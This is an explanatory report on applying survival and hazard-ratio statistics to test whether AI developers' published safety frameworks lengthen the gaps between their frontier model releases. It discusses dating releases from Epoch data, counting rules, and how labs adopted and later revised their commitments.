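# Using hazard models to test whether safety commitments slow frontier AI releases

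## What the test asks, and the statistics it rests on

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and on what the developer must do in response to the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by the end of 2025. Most include some promise to hold a model back if its protections are not ready. People who know the frameworks well disagree about whether such promises delay releases.

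Part of the disagreement can be tested with public release dates, by checking whether a lab goes longer between major releases after it adopts a safety framework. The test uses the statistics of waiting times, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive and engineers use to study how long machines run before they fail. No published study seems to have applied these methods to this question.

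### Three expectations

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the original case that labs should halt development when tests find dangerous capabilities their protections can't handle, and continue when tests find none. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines the commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to do so. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, written by a supporter of these policies, argues that even the early, rough versions helped, partly by making a pause more likely if protective measures came too slowly.

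Sceptics answer that competition will outweigh the commitments, because a lab that delays a release may lose ground to one that does not. The frameworks also allow labs to release anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most make their pause commitments discretionary, with wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Meta's threshold is met only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a rival's equally capable model could prevent it from being met. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

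Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of safety frameworks with METR in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He also describes how a lab could follow its framework without delaying anything. The lab itself judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and crossing one could force it to stop. He therefore felt great pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models had not crossed one, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Before the company dropped the commitment, Williams and Freund had also thought an actual pause unlikely, as they write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

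A more flattering reason to expect no delay is that a lab that knows which safeguards it will need can build them early. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it wrote that the policy implicitly requires a temporary pause in training if the company's models outrun its safety procedures, and that this gives the company a motive to solve the safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". Anthropic (2026) later reported that the policy had pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that it had put the stricter safeguards in place without an unreasonable burden on its operations. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the number of days, if any, that the work added to a launch.

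### What a framework contains

A typical framework starts from capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's is the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. Evaluations, which range from question sets to trials with human participants, test whether a model is near a threshold. If it is, the framework calls for safeguards, including limits on what users can get from the model and protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

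The most important part of a safety framework for release cadence (how often a lab makes major models available) is what happens when safeguards are late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting it; those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. A study that codes all adopters (labs with a published framework) the same way therefore mixes labs that promised to wait with those that did not.

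OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic with similar documents. Then, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France. The text of the agreement, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than many of the frameworks that came out of it. The signatories promise not to build or release a model if no safeguard can bring its risks under the thresholds.

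Four more companies joined later. Only ten of the original sixteen signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. The period after adoption is also short for most labs, since companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### Three meanings of "slow"

"Frameworks slow AI releases" can mean that the gaps between a lab's major releases get longer, that each model waits longer between the end of its training and its release, or that the capability of released models grows more slowly. Researchers can measure capability with an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Hazard models of release cadence measure only the gaps between releases.

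One of the three can change a lot while another barely changes. Suppose a lab finishes training a model every 60 days and releases each one 30 days later. It then adopts a framework that adds 20 days of testing to every model. If the lab keeps training the next model during testing, one gap between releases grows to 80 days and every later gap is 60 days again. The wait between training and release has risen permanently from 30 days to 50, but an analyst who looked only at gaps would conclude that the framework had almost no effect.

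A lab can also release models less often without slowing its capability gains. A lab that used to gain 5 index points every 60 days and now gains 10 points every 120 days releases half as often, but its released models are improving as fast as before.

Recent delays show the same difference. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". This lengthened the wait between training and release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the start of a training run by at least six weeks. A late start doesn't lengthen the wait after training, but it may well lengthen the gap between releases.

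Gaps have one great practical advantage, which is that anyone can date them. Labs seldom publish the day on which training ended.

### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let $T$ be the length of a gap in days, counted from a lab's latest major release. The survival function is the probability that the gap lasts beyond day $t$:

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

It starts at 1 and falls as $t$ grows. What "survives" here is the absence of a new release.

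The hazard is the rate at which the release arrives at day $t$, given that it has not arrived before:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}$$

The word has nothing to do with danger. When the hazard is small, its value per day is close to the probability that a lab with no release so far in this gap makes one today. Either function determines the other, because survival to day $t$ means escaping the hazard on every day up to then:

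$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

Any record of releases has to stop somewhere, and on that day nearly every lab is partway through a gap. If the record closes $C$ days into a gap, the analyst observes only

$$X = \min(T, C), \qquad \delta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \le C \\ 0 & \text{if } T > C \end{cases}$$

Statisticians call a gap with $\delta = 0$ censored. Its final length is unknown, but we know it is longer than $C$.

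Hazard models use that information. A completed gap of length $x$ contributes $h(x)S(x)$ to the likelihood, the probability of the whole record under a given hazard, and an open gap contributes $S(x)$. Suppose the hazard is a constant $h$ and the record holds $d$ releases over $E$ lab-days (one lab observed for one day is one lab-day). The likelihood is then $h^d e^{-hE}$, and it is largest at

$$\hat{h} = \frac{d}{E}$$

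So the estimate is simply releases divided by days of observation, and the days in the open gap count in full.

Leaving those days out can hide the effect being studied. In this invented example, a lab adopts its framework on the day of a major release, and the record covers 300 days before that date and 300 days after it.

| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Completed gaps | five, averaging 60 days | two, of 55 and 65 days |
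| Open gap | none | 180 days so far |
| Average completed gap | 60 days | 60 days |
| Releases per lab-day | 5/300 = 0.0167 | 2/300 = 0.0067 |

The average of completed gaps has not changed, even though the lab has gone from five releases in 300 days to two. Counting the open gap as if it had ended today gives an average of 100 days, which is still too low because the gap has not ended.

Counting only completed gaps tends to hide a slowdown after adoption, because open gaps fall at the end of the record, which for adopters is the period after adoption. A lab that adopted 100 days before the record closes cannot have a completed gap of more than 100 days that began after adoption, however slow it has become. Long gaps are also more likely to be open when the record closes, because they cover more of the calendar. With a constant hazard and an average gap of 60 days, the gap in progress on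 a randomly chosen date has an average full length of 120 days.

The invented lab's record is still not good evidence of a slowdown. If its hazard had stayed at one release per 60 days, it would have had about a one-in-eight chance of making two or fewer releases in 300 days.

### The hazard ratio

To compare releases with and without a framework, divide one hazard by the other:

$$HR = \frac{h_1(t)}{h_0(t)}$$

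Here $h_1$ is the hazard with a framework in force and $h_0$ the hazard the same lab would have had without one. A ratio below 1 means slower releases. The lab in the table has an estimated ratio of 0.0067/0.0167, or 0.4.

Supporters who think safety commitments delay releases should expect a hazard ratio below 1. Sceptics should expect a ratio of about 1, as should anyone who thinks labs prepare in time to avoid delays. A ratio near 1 could therefore mean either that labs ignored their frameworks or that they met the requirements without having to delay. Distinguishing between these explanations requires other evidence, such as whether the promised safeguards were running on the day of release.

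Even a framework that does cause delays may reduce the release rate only slightly, because the commitments are conditional and a lab whose safeguards are usually ready will rarely have to stop. Suppose a framework adds 30 days to one in ten gaps between releases, and the gaps otherwise average 60 days. The average gap rises to 63 days, and the release rate falls by about 5 percent.

For a larger effect, take a lab whose average gap grows from 60 days to 75. With a constant hazard, $S(t) = e^{-ht}$, and the average gap is the area under that curve:

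$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{1}{h}$$

The hazard is then 1/60 per day before the change and 1/75 after it, so the hazard ratio is 60/75 = 0.8. The lab is 20 percent less likely to release on any given day. It makes about 4.9 major releases a year instead of 6.1, and the share of gaps longer than 90 days rises from 22 percent to 30 percent.

The match between a ratio of 0.8 and those 15 extra days depends on a constant hazard, which describes a real lab poorly. A company that released a major model yesterday is unlikely to release another today, and the chance grows as the next model nears completion. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the days since the last release, a ratio of 0.8 lengthens a 60-day average gap to only about 67 days, and a ratio of 0.64 is needed to reach 75.

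## Building the record of major releases

Estimating how a lab's release hazard changes requires a dated list of its major releases. No official list exists, so the analyst has to collect dates, decide which releases are major, and check what each date refers to. These choices can change the average gap between a lab's releases by far more than the three days in the earlier example, where a framework delayed one release in ten. The analyst should therefore set the counting rule before comparing any releases with adoption dates.

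### Where the dates come from

Epoch AI maintains the largest public database of AI models, with more than 3,500 entries going back to 1950. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies for the database if it has reliable documentation, learns from data and has been trained. Epoch labels a model "notable" if it has over 5,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train (or 1 percent of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher), has over a million monthly users, set a new state of the art, or mattered historically. Staff can also add the label at their discretion.

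Another label, "frontier", depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Epoch AI's *Records* defines frontier models as the top five by training compute on their release date. The database's front page uses the top ten, and sets the citation threshold for notability at 1,000 instead of 5,000. Anyone who needs these labels should recompute them from the underlying columns.

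Epoch aims to add the most prominent models to its database within days, but others can take months. Citations also accumulate slowly, so a model from 2023 has had more time to become notable than one from 2026. A missing release merges two gaps between releases into one long gap, so missing releases near the end of the record could make a developer appear to slow down after adopting a safety commitment when it did not. Ending the record a few months before the download date removes most of this problem.

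Some of Epoch's release dates are placeholders. Epoch enters the 15th when it knows only the month and 1 July when it knows only the year. It also treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as different organisations, so an analyst has to merge them before computing the gaps between Google's releases.

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores is a better starting point because it leaves out thousands of minor models and puts the rest on one scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. One version, from Epoch AI's study of whether AI progress has sped up, covers 149 models up to 17 December 2025. The newest full version, from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, runs to 13 August 2026 and fills several gaps in the older one.

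Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so a new model or benchmark result can change the score of a model released years ago. GPT-4 has 126 points in the September 2026 table, but by November it had 122 in Globaia's charts, which use the same index.

The labs' own announcements are the best evidence for when a given model was released, but they are a poor way to build the list of major releases, because labs also announce minor updates and decide for themselves which releases to call a new generation. They work better as a check on a list compiled from another source.

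### Four counting rules

Most published counts use named flagships, the models that a lab presents as its best at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a version of this rule that includes mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and excludes minor variants. The rule matches how people talk about models, but someone has to judge whether Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.1 is a new flagship or an update. A lab will also seem to release flagships faster if it starts giving new version numbers to smaller updates.

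One rule counts a release as major if the model is in the top ten by training compute, so the model's name doesn't affect whether it counts. But labs seldom disclose compute. Epoch AI has a figure for 38 percent of the models in its database, and the figures it marks "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30. The rule also misses progress that doesn't come from larger training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

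A stricter rule counts a release only if it beats the best ECI score of any lab so far. In the December 2025 table, 13 releases since GPT-4 (including GPT-4 itself) pass this test: nine from OpenAI, three from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Labs such as Meta and xAI have none, so the rule cannot measure their cadence. It also makes each lab's count of major releases depend on its rivals. If one lab keeps a steady pace while another speeds up, the steady lab will set fewer records and seem to have slowed down. This is a serious flaw when the rivals may be labs without a framework.

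The fourth rule compares each lab with itself. A release counts if it beats the lab's own earlier best ECI score. Every lab can then have events, and the rivals' scores do not enter. This is the rule behind the event table at the end of this section, and it has flaws of its own:

- A tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max beat the company's earlier best by 0.01 points in the December 2025 table, though Epoch's uncertainty range for its score is 13 points wide.
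- A near miss doesn't count at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 150.25, just below the 150.33 of GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation per answer.
- One very strong model can hide the releases that follow it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored about a point below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier.

Models that one lab launches on the same day should count as one release, whatever rule defines a major release. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together on 16 April 2025, and counting them separately would add a gap of zero days that doesn't reflect how long the lab waited between releases.

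### How much the rule matters

Published figures for the pace of frontier model releases differ widely. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated and unreviewed compilation, counts broadly. It includes public language models from ten labs and reports one release every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counts 67 flagships from seven labs, treating same-day launches as one. The average gap between releases across all seven labs fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

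The next table compares the number of releases under different rules. The last two rows are this report's own calculations from Epoch's December 2025 table, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Rule | Labs | Releases, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any public frontier language model (Keenable) | 10 | 160 |
| Named flagship (Segreto) | 7 | 44 |
| New best ECI score for the lab | the same 7 | 41 |
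| New best ECI score overall | all | 13 |

The totals for flagships and for each lab's own best scores are close, but the two rules do not pick the same releases. Segreto's average gaps for single labs are well below those that come from applying the own-best rule to the September 2026 table, with each gap assigned to the year in which it ended:

| Average gap in days | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
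|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, flagships (Segreto) | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Anthropic, own best score | 147 | 80 | 49 |
| OpenAI, flagships (Segreto) | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| OpenAI, own best score | 129 | 72 | 44 |

Both labs speed up under either rule, but the levels under the two rules differ by between a quarter and two thirds, which is more than most plausible effects of a safety framework. An analyst who used one rule for the years before adoption and the other for the years after could produce almost any hazard ratio.

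These averages also leave out gaps that have not yet ended. By mid-July 2026, OpenAI had gone 84 days without beating the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, longer than any of its completed gaps that year. It did release GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, but that model scored slightly lower.

Published counts disagree even on whether Google's releases sped up or slowed down in 2026. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which leaves out point releases and minor checkpoints, found that Google's release pace was nearly flat through 2025 and then rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. Segreto found that the gaps between Google's releases widened in 2026. Both counts are secondary compilations with at least one large omission. They report that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score about 20 points above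 Llama 4. An analyst should check every release and every long gap in such a list against the lab's announcements.

### What a release date refers to

A lab may release a model in stages, first announcing it and showing results, then letting selected testers try it, putting it in a consumer app, opening it to developers through an API (an interface for using the model from other software), and finally declaring it generally available. Google published an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and the stable version on 17 June, 84 days later. Epoch's records list OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024, but it was released on 16 April 2025.

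Epoch AI's mid-2026 table has separate columns for the date a particular version was released and the date the model was first published. Comparing these columns with the December 2025 table reveals several doubtful dates.

| Model | December 2025 table | Date in Epoch's later records | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 4 March 2024 (publication) | The older date is the stamp in the model's version name |
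| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 17 February 2025 (publication) | API access came after the launch |
| Mistral 7B | 27 May 2024 | 27 September 2023 (first version) | The older table used the date of version 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 13 December 2023 (version release) | Unclear |

The error is only four days for Claude 3 Opus but eight months for Mistral 7B. Correcting the second error moves Mistral 7B ahead of Mistral's other models in the table.

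Correcting one date at a time can make things worse. Epoch dates xAI's Grok 2 to 12 December 2024, for a version released that day, but its publication date for the model is 13 August. The gaps around Grok 3 depend on which kind of date goes with which model:

| Dates used | Grok 2 to Grok 3 | Grok 3 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Version release for all three | 118 days | 91 days |
| Publication for all three | 188 days | 142 days |
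| Publication for Grok 3, version release for Grok 2 | 67 days | 142 days |

xAI's releases get closer together over time if either kind of date is used consistently. Mixing the two kinds makes the second gap more than twice as long as the first. If a lab had adopted its safety framework around the time of Grok 3, the mixed dates would look like good evidence of a slowdown.

Pairing a score with the wrong date can do the same damage. The December 2025 table has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024, with 132.3 points. Epoch later split the model into a May version with 127 points and a September version with almost 133, so the older table seems to have combined the September score with a May date. This makes the score that later Google models must beat too high from May onward. In the older table, Google's next own-best release comes 242 days later, in January 2025, while the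 September 2026 table has two further records in between. Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, so the false gap starts just when an analyst would look for the framework's effect.

The most suitable release date for this test is the first day the public could use the model without an individual invitation, whether in an app or through an API. Most frameworks make promises about deployment, and public deployment begins that day. The dataset should record announcement, preview and API dates in separate columns, because a framework could lengthen one stage without changing another. For example, if a lab starts giving outside testers a month with each model before public release, dating its releases by the first preview would miss the delay.

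### Shorter gaps without faster progress

A lab can change how often it releases models without changing how fast their capabilities improve. It can release more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps, and something like this happened at Anthropic. In the September 2026 table, its best score rose by 15.3 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, in steps averaging 120 days apart. It rose by another 8.2 points by Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in steps averaging 68 days apart. The gaps almost halved, while the yearly gain fell from about 15 points to about 11. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic's progress slowed, but the shorter gaps certainly don't show that it sped up.

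Other labs have made similar changes. Segreto argues that the gaps between releases most recently halved partly because labs stopped saving improvements for one annual flagship, a change they can make only once. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google was still speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, a new model only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon.

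The switch to smaller updates could distort the test because it overlaps with the years when most frameworks appeared. If a lab adopts a framework and moves to monthly updates in the same year, its hazard rises, and the framework will seem to have accelerated releases.

One remedy is to count a release only if it raises capability by a minimum amount. The investor Tunguz counted only steps of at least three points in the best score on another capability index, and found a median gap of about three and a half months in a sample starting in November 2025. In Epoch's December 2025 table, requiring a gain of one point over the lab's last counted release would remove 5 of the 54 releases listed below. Raising the threshold makes the gaps depend more on how fast capability grows and less on how often the lab releases anything, so a minimum gain is best used in a second analysis alongside the main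 one.

To measure progress in capability, Epoch uses days instead of releases as the unit. It draws a line between successive best scores to get a value for every day, so that more frequent releases alone do not look like faster progress.

Gaps measured across the whole industry have a further problem. If lab $i$ makes $r_i$ releases a day, the industry makes the sum of them, and the average gap between any two successive releases is

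$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{\sum_i r_i}$$

If four labs each release a model every 120 days, the industry averages one release every 30 days. If four more labs join at the same pace, the average gap falls to 15 days, although no lab has sped up. Segreto found a fall of about that size between 2024 and 2025. His figures for individual labs show that OpenAI and Anthropic did speed up, but he attributes much of the industry-wide fall to new entrants.

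The entrants have become more important since then. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis counted six labs with models above 50 points on its index, where the top score was 60. For most of the time since late 2022, one or two labs at a time had held the top of that index. A study of safety frameworks should therefore measure only the gaps between releases from the same lab.

### The event table

The table below is an original calculation that applies the own-best rule to Epoch's December 2025 data. It covers nine labs with at least two qualifying releases since January 2023 and at least one scored model from 2025. Older models count only toward a lab's earlier best. If a lab launched several models on one day, the table includes only the highest scorer.

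The record ends on 17 December 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Extending it past that change would mix two rather different versions of Anthropic's policy. The table uses Epoch's original dates, including the doubtful ones, so that anyone can reproduce it from a single public file. The last column applies the same rule to the September 2026 data over the same period to show how much the revisions matter.

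| Lab | Releases that beat the lab's earlier best ECI score | Number | Days in open gap | Number in September 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar 2023), GPT-4 Turbo (9 Apr 2024), GPT-4o (13 May 2024), GPT-4o update (6 Aug 2024), o1-mini (12 Sep 2024), o1 (17 Dec 2024), o3 (16 Apr 2025), o3-pro (10 Jun 2025), GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct 2025), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec 2025) | 11 | 6 | 11 |
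| Anthropic | Claude 2 (11 Jul 2023), Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet update (22 Oct 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb 2025), Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 Aug 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov 2025) | 9 | 23 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Pro (15 Feb 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash (23 May 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro (24 May 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (9 Apr 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro update (17 Jun 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025) | 7 | 29 | 9 |
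| Alibaba | Qwen-14B (28 Sep 2023), Qwen2-72B (7 Jun 2024), Qwen2.5-72B (19 Sep 2024), Qwen2.5-Max (25 Jan 2025), Qwen3-235B (29 Apr 2025), Qwen3-235B Thinking (25 Jul 2025), Qwen3-Max (24 Sep 2025) | 7 | 84 | 6 |
| Meta | LLaMA-65B (24 Feb 2023), Llama 2-70B (18 Jul 2023), Llama 3-70B (18 Apr 2024), Llama 3.1-405B (23 Jul 2024), Llama 4 Maverick (5 Apr 2025) | 5 | 256 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Coder 33B (2 Nov 2023), DeepSeek-V2 (7 May 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (20 Jan 2025), DeepSeek-R1 update (28 May 2025), DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (29 Sep 2025) | 5 | 79 | 7 |
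| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B (11 Dec 2023), Mistral Large (26 Feb 2024), Mixtral 8x22B (17 Apr 2024), Mistral Large 2 (18 Nov 2024), Mistral Medium 3 (7 May 2025) | 5 | 224 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 2 (12 Dec 2024), Grok 3 mini (9 Apr 2025), Grok 4 (9 Jul 2025) | 3 | 161 | 4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (12 Jul 2025), Kimi K2 Thinking (6 Nov 2025) | 2 | 41 | 2 |

That makes 54 releases. Each lab's first release only begins its first gap, so there are 45 completed gaps and 9 open ones. The September 2026 data has 62 releases for the same labs and period, so refitted scores and repaired entries alone changed the count by about 15 percent.

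The December table omits some well-known models. One is GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, which most flagship counts would include, and which would split OpenAI's longest gap of 392 days into gaps of 237 and 155. Its absence may not matter under the own-best rule, because the September 2026 table scores it 0.2 points below the original GPT-4. Omitting DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024 is more damaging, because it would have been a clear record for DeepSeek and would have split a 258-day gap into gaps of 233 and 25 days. Anthropic's first Claude is also missing. Claude Instant has a score but no date, so it cannot be placed. The September 2026 table dates it to August 2023, which makes it a record and shortens the gap before Claude 3 Opus from 233 days to 204.

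The one-day gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from the doubtful Gemini entry described above. An analyst could merge launches within a few days of each other, provided the same window applies to every lab.

The gaps in coverage are more serious for developers that adopted safety frameworks than for individual models. Magic and Cohere, two of the three developers whose frameworks set no conditions for halting deployment, do not appear in the December table. The third, NVIDIA, has only one entry of its own, for a model it did not release. Researchers therefore cannot use these data to compare developers whose frameworks set such conditions with those whose frameworks do not.

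## Dating and grading the safety commitments

The event table gives the date of each release. To fit a hazard model, the analyst also has to know whether each lab had a safety framework on each day of the record, including days without a release, so every lab that adopted one needs a start date. The analyst also has to decide whether a firm promise to hold back a dangerous model counts the same as a vague one, and how to treat later changes to a promise.

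### Who adopted, and when

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. The table below combines the date of each lab's first version with the event table, which ends on 17 December 2025. The counts are this report's own calculation. Each lab's days are counted from its first release in the event table, and the counts exclude that release.

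| Lab | First framework | Lab-days without | Lab-days with | Releases without | Releases with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 70 | 820 | 0 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (beta) | 279 | 730 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 92 | 579 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 710 | 317 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 60 | 310 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba | none | 811 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
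| DeepSeek | none | 776 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral | none | 737 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Moonshot | none | 158 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3,693 | 2,756 | 18 | 27 |

Meta is the only lab with completed gaps both before and after its adoption date. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have none before adoption, although the September 2026 data would give Anthropic one. The record therefore mostly allows comparisons between adopters and other labs, and provides very little evidence of how the same lab behaved before and after adoption.

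Seven more developers have frameworks but are not in the event table. Naver published in June 2024, Magic in July 2024, and G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA in February 2025. Meta's and xAI's frameworks also appeared that February, so seven of the twelve came out between the 3rd and the 17th, around the French summit that the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline.

Of the four labs without a framework, only Mistral had promised one at Seoul. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed five other signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two more signatories, IBM and Samsung, are partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework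 covers on-device AI.

Little had changed by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, reports no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai (Zhipu's new name), and urges Mistral to publish one. These four labs still work under other rules, and the institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment. Zhu's archive still covered only twelve developers in September.

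### Which day counts as the start

The table dates each commitment's adoption to the day it was first published. That date is public and easy to check, but three other dates could also be justified.

A lab may start changing its procedures when it makes a pledge, well before it publishes a framework. Dating adoption from the Seoul pledge of 21 May 2024 (or from publication, if that came first) moves 258 of Meta's lab-days, 60 of xAI's and 575 of Mistral's into the group with a framework, even though Mistral has not published one.

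A commitment can also be dated from the day the policy takes effect. Anthropic prints an effective date on its policy, and version 3.0 took effect on the day the company announced it. The date is less clear for xAI, which called its first document a draft and replaced it on 20 August 2025, and for OpenAI, which called its first framework a beta and kept it until 15 April 2025. Counting only finished versions moves 675 lab-days out of the group with a framework.

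The analyst could also start from the first model that the lab tested under its framework, since a safety commitment can't delay a release until there is a model to test. But the start date would then depend on the outcome. If a framework delays the first model by two months, those two months count as time without a framework. Claude 3 Opus was released 233 days after Claude 2, and 163 of those days fell after Anthropic adopted its framework. This rule would count those 163 days, and the release itself, as part of the period before the framework.

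The next table, also an original calculation, shows how each choice changes the nine-lab record. The raw hazard ratio is the rate of releases per lab-day with a framework divided by the rate without one. The last row uses each lab's first qualifying release after publication as a proxy for the first model tested.

| Start date | Lab-days with | Lab-days without | Releases with | Releases without | Raw hazard ratio |
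|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | 2,756 | 3,693 | 27 | 18 | 2.0 |
| Seoul pledge or publication, whichever came first | 3,649 | 2,800 | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |
| First version not called a draft or beta | 2,081 | 4,368 | 20 | 25 | 1.7 |
| First release after publication | 2,355 | 4,094 | 22 | 23 | 1.7 |

These ratios exceed 1 because the labs that release most often also adopted frameworks, and because most of the days with a framework fall in 2024 and 2025, when releases came faster. The ratios therefore don't estimate the effect of a framework, but the choice of start date alone changes the ratio by about a quarter.

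The choice between draft and final dates can reverse the result for a single lab. If xAI's framework is dated from its draft, the company made no releases in the 60 days before and two in the 310 days after. If it is dated from the finished version, the company made two releases in the 251 days before and none in the 119 days after.

### What happens after adoption

Labs often revise their frameworks, so a lab-day in 2023 and one in 2026 may fall under very different commitments. Zhu's archive holds 43 framework versions, including files that a developer replaced without changing the version label. Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new in 12 revisions, counting as a commitment any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how firmly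 they must act, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75 percent), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. However, most of the changes that Google DeepMind and Meta made to existing commitments in April 2026 strengthened them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so a framework can get longer even if its existing commitments are weakened.

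The count gives every change the same weight. Zhu recorded one weakening when Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve months, and one when Anthropic removed a promise to pause training. The 75 percent figure therefore shows the direction in which the commitments changed, but not how much less likely they became to delay a release.

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an explanation from the developer, such as a changelog or a blog post. A reader relying on that explanation could not fully identify 64 percent of the material changes. For 34 percent, the developer mentioned the general kind of commitment without making clear how it had changed, and for 30 percent it did not indicate the change. The other four revisions, all xAI's, had no explanation. Anyone coding frameworks for a hazard model therefore has to compare the framework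 texts directly.

Version numbers don't reliably show when a commitment changed. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework without changing the number. The new text changed the trigger for Meta's promise not to release a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". OpenAI and Meta have also each published a revision the day before a major launch, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

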